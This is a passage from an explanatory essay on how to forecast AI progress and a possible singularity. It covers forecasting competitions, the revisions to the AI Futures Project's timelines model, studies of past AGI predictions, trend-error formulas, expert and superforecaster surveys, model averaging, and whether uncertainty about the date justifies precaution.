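The largest tests are the competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since around 1980, in which entrants forecast thousands of business and economic series whose later values they cannot see. In the early rounds, sophisticated statistical methods did no better than simple ones. Later results have been more mixed. In 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series. The winner combined a simple statistical method with a neural network and beat the organisers' simple benchmark by almost 10 per cent, but all six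 entries that used machine learning alone did worse than that benchmark. In 2020, entrants forecast sales at Walmart, and machine learning methods clearly performed best.

A complex method has more parameters to estimate, and with few data it fits random variation as if it were a pattern. The recent winners avoided this by training on many thousands of similar series at once. A forecaster of the singularity has only one unfinished history and no similar series. The warning about fitting many parameters to few points therefore applies to AI forecasting, but the recent successes of complex methods don't show that they would work there.

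The ranking of methods does not carry over to AI either. Simple methods do well in these competitions partly because most businesses change little over the next few months or years. The dispute about AI is whether progress will continue as before. An exponential curve cannot represent AI taking over research, so its good record on ordinary series is no evidence that this won't happen.

In AI forecasting, simple methods have so far done at least as well as complex ones. If the revenue of the leading AI companies keeps growing about fourfold a year, as it has recently, it will rise from $20 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project's elaborate replacement model gives similar dates for full automation of programming. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each used a much cruder comparison with the brain than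 Cotra's and arrived at the late 2020s. If present expectations are right, they were closer than she was. But Moravec used the same kind of comparison to predict 2010 and later 2040, so Kurzweil and Legg may have been partly lucky.

### Charts and authority

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that computers lend prophets of doom an "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". He cites as a precedent *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a simulation called World3 to warn that growth in population and industry would end in collapse. He adds that such numbers turn a question about values into a technical one, on which only approved experts may speak.

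The RE-Bench chart supports Recht. Readers saw a curve fitted to data and could easily assume that it produced the dates. They could be similarly misled by the curve that the group showed the public, which wasn't generated by running its model. The precedent Recht cites, World3, is weaker evidence. He groups it with Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s, but World3's main scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century.

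Recht also calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they intend to build. This is Popper's Oedipus effect again, and it makes early successes less impressive. A prediction that OpenAI will earn $18 billion is easier to get right if OpenAI is planning to. But companies can plan a technology and still fail to make it work. AI companies surely wanted a higher score on SWE-bench in 2025, but their results fell far short of the prediction.

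The modellers answer that people have to act on some view of the future, and that without a model, even a flawed one, they would have only intuition. They point out that someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is relying on a guess about AI, even if that person never states it. They compare their work with the war games that armies use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. Officers who have played such a game may be less surprised by a real war, even though nobody expects the game to predict it.

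Other people can also find the errors in a model. An outsider found the nine-month bug within about two months, which no one could have done with an intuition. This only helps if someone checks the model carefully, though. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* is by someone who had already explored the same code and switched off the super-exponential curve as suspicious, but had missed most of what titotal found. Millions of people saw the story or a video about it, but very few read the code.

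### Which errors detail removes

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The new version estimates separately when AI will automate programming, when it will match the best researchers at choosing experiments, and how fast it will improve after that. Using median settings for both, it puts the superhuman coder in December 2031 instead of January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five years:

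| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New values for parameters, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the programming | about 2 years |
| Computing needed for experiments | about 1 year |

The top two rows correct parameter errors. The other two mainly correct the model's structure, along with the bug titotal found. The old model assumed that software does not get harder to improve, which amounts to setting β to zero, and it left out experiments. The forecasters say that rebuilding the model changed their views more than all the new evidence on AI that year did.

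Varying the old model's parameters would not have revealed those omissions, because the parameters covered only what the model already included. Its spread of dates reflected the forecasters' uncertainty about the parameter values, assuming that the equations were right. They allowed for some uncertainty about the equations by giving 45 per cent of the weight to the super-exponential curve and most of the rest to the exponential, but no data determined those weights.

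Detail is most useful when it divides a quantity into parts that people can measure separately. Cotra's model separated the price of computing, spending and efficiency, so Crox could replace the wrong number five years later and keep the rest, which nobody could do with the doomsday equation. Detail can also correct a known omission, such as the need for experiments. But it can't show what shape a curve will take beyond the data, and each added part requires the modeler to choose another curve. Under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replacing the new model's super-exponential curve with an exponential one moves the predicted automation of programming from 2029 to 2034.

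The forecasters do not fully trust the new model's dates either. Lifland moved its median date for the automation of programming from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found, and gave an 80 per cent range of 2027 to 2085. Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for this had become earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had become earlier by a similar amount.

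## How much caution does a singularity forecast need?

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since 1950, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show how forecasters go wrong. Many early predictions were too soon, while most of the recent forecasts of AI progress have underestimated its speed. A reader therefore can't correct a new forecast just by adding or subtracting a few years.

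### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions that gave a date. To make them comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He also sorted them into 62 by experts, such as AI researchers, and 33 by others, such as journalists.

The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be wrong by at least 25 years. Expertise made no visible difference to how far ahead the dates lay. About a third of the experts' dates (21 of 62) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 dates from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

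A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during their careers. The pattern in forecast dates doesn't prove that anyone reasoned this way, and Armstrong and Sotala call it only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

They also tested a popular joke that futurists expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of those dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke does not hold in general. The test covers only this strict version, and forecasters might still prefer dates that they will live to see.

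Reducing a forecast to a single year leaves out its range, as Vinge's forecast shows. In 1993 he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that fits his description, but the wider range is still open. Armstrong's midpoint rule reduces that range to 2017, which would count as a failure. That year is also inside the popular window, since it is 24 years after Vinge wrote.

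Armstrong and Sotala mostly blame the task for the poor results. People develop reliable judgement when they do the same thing often and soon find out whether they were right, but a forecaster of human-level AI makes one prediction and may wait decades for the answer. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's predictions and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field. It concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Much of the wider evidence for models comes from work such as medical diagnosis, where similar cases recur, so it gives less support to a model of something that has never happened.

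### How errors grow with distance

Technology costs have a better record, because thousands of old forecasts can be reconstructed and checked. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond collected cost data for dozens of technologies. For each past year, they extended the trend using only earlier data and compared the result with the actual costs that followed.

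They modelled costs as falling at a steady average rate, with a random shock every year. In the simplest version, the typical error after τ years is

K √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock on a logarithmic scale, and m is the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term under the root comes from the shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from error in measuring the trend, which grows in proportion to the length of the forecast and eventually becomes the larger of the two. The table gives the typical forecast error in units of K.

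| Years ahead | Trend from 6 years of data | Trend from 60 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 11.0 | 5.8 |

METR's record of time horizons covers about seven years, so the middle column applies to AI. Suppose a typical shock multiplies or divides the quantity by 1.5. A forecast twelve years ahead is then typically wrong by a factor of 11. If the quantity doubles every year, the forecast date for reaching a given level is off by about three and a half years.

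That is the error when the trend itself never changes. Someone who doesn't know whether progress will stay exponential should expect a larger one.

Human judgement also gets worse the further ahead people forecast. Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting competitions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Even 300 days is short compared with the decades in most singularity forecasts.

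### The opposite mistake

In recent years, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, has found that AI has advanced faster than people predicted. The many premature dates therefore don't show that AI will always take longer than people say.

In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about long-term risks and the technologies behind them. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table comes from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

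| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four of these outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

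The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

The institute's more recent panel of AI experts made the same kind of mistake. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2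 had therefore solved five, when the median expert had expected about two in 2026. Three extra problems would be weak evidence on their own, but other comparisons also suggest that the experts underestimated progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months.

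Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. He attributes his errors partly to assuming a rate of progress between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. That was a sensible hedge when nobody knew which trend would last.

Most of these surprises concern code, mathematics and exams, where answers are easy to check. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, about an earlier set of forecasts on that website, likewise reports that people underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of publications. Overall, those forecasts showed no bias. So a forecaster has good reason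 to expect high test scores early, but not to predict every economic effect sooner.

Asking the most accurate forecasters does not settle long-run questions either. In the 2022 study, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of this century. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not clearly beat the formula.

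### Different dates for different events

Current forecasts for advanced AI run from 2027 to the next century, partly because they describe different things.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's spring 2026 survey of its panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's forecast date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come after 2065. The superforecasters'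 median date was 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which AGI is as likely as not. It assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't, the probability by 2050 is about 40 per cent, and the even-chance date is nearer 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians of a group don't multiply exactly.)

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. The chance that machines could fully take over every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap seems to come mostly from the wording of the questions, which is a reason to distrust either date on its own.

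The Metaculus question about the first general AI system also requires the system to assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could delay that milestone by years without affecting the institute's, which excludes physical work.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI. It is narrower than the institute's AGI, because such a system might still be a poor lawyer. But people who expect an intelligence explosion think the other abilities would follow quickly, so most of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from real disagreement rather than different definitions.

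In December 2025, the same group had moved its dates later, to 2034 for superintelligence, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. Three months afterwards, it moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that one reason for the second change was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI needs to automate coding from three years to one year. With his doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

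A median also hides how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that refers to variance, the panel's combined range is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. A reader who consults only one expert, even one who admits to being unsure, will see too little of the uncertainty.

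### Testing a forecast before relying on it

A forecast needs an event that people can recognise when it happens, and it is easy to get this wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23 per cent. It first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey (2025) pointed out that the two are different. Someone who is certain that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

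The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 is hard to test because outsiders can't observe what a company would rather do, and the exception for a "deliberate slowdown" could cover anything from a two-week pause to a treaty. If 2027 passes without such an AI, people could still argue about whether the forecast failed. A stricter version would use an observable measure, such as the share of a laboratory's experiments that AI designs without human help, and specify how long a pause must last to cancel the prediction.

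The modeller also has to choose a measure and say in advance which value corresponds to the event. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that no one knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding. They added two measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. Agreement among the three would be reassuring, but less so than agreement among independent measures, because better models raise all three at once.

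The obvious way to test a curve is to fit it to part of the data and predict the rest. METR's January 2026 trends allow a small test of this kind, because METR calculated them before testing Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. GPT-5, released six months before Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 214 minutes.

| Trend used | Predicted horizon for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | 6.8 hours |
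| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 9.3 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | 14.7 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three predictions lie within it, so the test could not have rejected any of them. The slowest and fastest trends take about 18 months to differ tenfold, so a forecaster who holds back only the last few months of data will pass the test whichever trend is right.

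The same new measurements can test people's forecasts. In the institute's spring survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached three hours and six minutes in May 2026. If that horizon doubled every 131 days, it would pass eight hours in about six months. The trend and the median forecast differ by several years, so the result will be strong evidence against one of them, provided METR has enough long tasks to measure it.

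Trying different parameter values is not enough, as the failed population forecast of 1960 showed. The forecaster should also fit each curve shape by the same method and report all the dates, including "never".

Armstrong and Sotala suggest another check for curves that leave out causes. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still have worked. Hanson's growth phases do poorly, because they conflict with many plausible views of how the Industrial Revolution came about, including any in which luck played a large part. Moore's law does better, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe. The check can't establish which view of history is correct, but it shows what a forecaster has to believe about history to rely on the model.

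Anyone who thinks AI time horizons would have grown more slowly if investors had lost interest in 2023 is forecasting investment as well as technology. They should say how their predicted date would change if the money ran out.

### Averaging models that disagree

After all these tests, a forecaster may still have several models that fit the data but make different predictions. A weighted average of those predictions reflects the forecaster's belief in every model, which would be lost by choosing only the most plausible one.

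As an invented example, take three models of whether some event will happen by 2035. The forecaster gives the first a 50 per cent chance of being right, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent. The models put the chance of the event at 5, 30 and 70 per cent. The overall probability is

0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 2.5% + 9% + 14% = 25.5%

This average is five times the figure from the forecaster's favourite model. More than half of it comes from the model the forecaster trusts least, so the result is sensitive to that model's weight. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the third model to the first lowers the average to 19 per cent, and moving a tenth the other way raises it to 32 per cent.

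The effect of new evidence on the weights can be calculated. If next year's data are twice as likely under the third model as under either of the others, its weight rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and the average becomes about 33 per cent. Forecasters can also use this calculation to decide beforehand what would count against a model. If no possible result would lower a model's weight, the forecaster isn't treating it as a claim about the world.

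The three models could all be wrong. If the forecaster gives that possibility a fifth of the weight, the overall probability could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, depending on the probability assigned in that case. A forecast of "25.5 per cent" is far too precise, and "somewhere around a quarter, perhaps a good deal more" would better reflect the uncertainty.

Averaging probabilities also works when one model levels off and never reaches the event. That model gives no date, so an average date can't be calculated, but its probability of zero can still be averaged with the others.

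The weights are still a matter of judgement, and the arithmetic does not improve them. But it does help two people who disagree find out whether they differ about the models or about how much to trust each one.

### Does doubt about the date make AI safer?

A singularity could come early even if nobody can predict its date, so this uncertainty doesn't support the conclusion sceptics sometimes draw from it, that there is nothing to worry about yet.

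AI could also cause serious trouble without a singularity. Ord, who argues that a finite-time singularity is harder to reach than many models suggest, considers a case in which AI only makes research ten times as fast. Progress would follow the same curve, but each year would bring what used to take a decade. A company that released a new model every six months would release one about every 18 days, and a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of change at the old pace.

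This acceleration is an illustration, not a prediction, but the sceptics' bottleneck argument allows for it. If only people can do the last tenth of the work, an explosion would be impossible, but this acceleration would not.

He gives several reasons to worry about speed itself. Work on making AI safe may not accelerate as much as work on making it capable. Larger jumps between models leave society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A lead of a few months would also become a much larger lead in capability, which could encourage companies to take risks to stay ahead.

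In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence will arrive and transform the world within a few years. He says that such enormous changes are rare and that claims about them need correspondingly strong evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against these claims. He thinks the best objections show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that responsible sceptics must allow that the believers might be right.

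Williams is persuasive about what the objections show, but being right about the direction is a fairly low standard. Speed matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare. If AI takes over office work during the next fifty years, schools and tax systems can adapt as it happens, while the same change in five years might need emergency measures. A sceptic who is right about speed has therefore answered a large part of the practical question, though nobody yet knows whether the sceptic is right.

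Governments have received similar advice. The first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty countries, reported that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary but waiting may let the harm happen first.

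Whether to act early depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Suppose a precaution uses one unit of resources and prevents the loss of ten if the event happens by 2035, but is wasted otherwise. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event is above 10 per cent. The average of 25.5 per cent is well above that, even after allowing for the doubts about its weights, so a better forecast would not change the decision. Someone who used only the favourite model, which gives a probability of 5 per cent, would wrongly reject the precaution.

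The same arithmetic limits how far caution should go. If the precaution meant giving up five units, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the event were above 50 per cent. A large enough imagined loss can seem to justify almost any precaution, so the person proposing one also needs to show that it would reduce the harm, and to count what people would give up. Halting AI research could delay new medicines, for example, and young people who abandon long training because of a forecast may regret it.

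Precautions that help whether progress is fast or slow depend least on the forecast date being right. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but less likely than not. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Ord's proposal that laboratories report how long each round of improvement takes would meet this standard. Reporting would be a small burden, and it would give early warning of a fast acceleration and evidence of a slow one. The heavy taxes on large families that von Foerster and his colleagues mentioned in 1960 would have done much worse, because parents would have paid them for decades to prevent population growth that was about to slow anyway.
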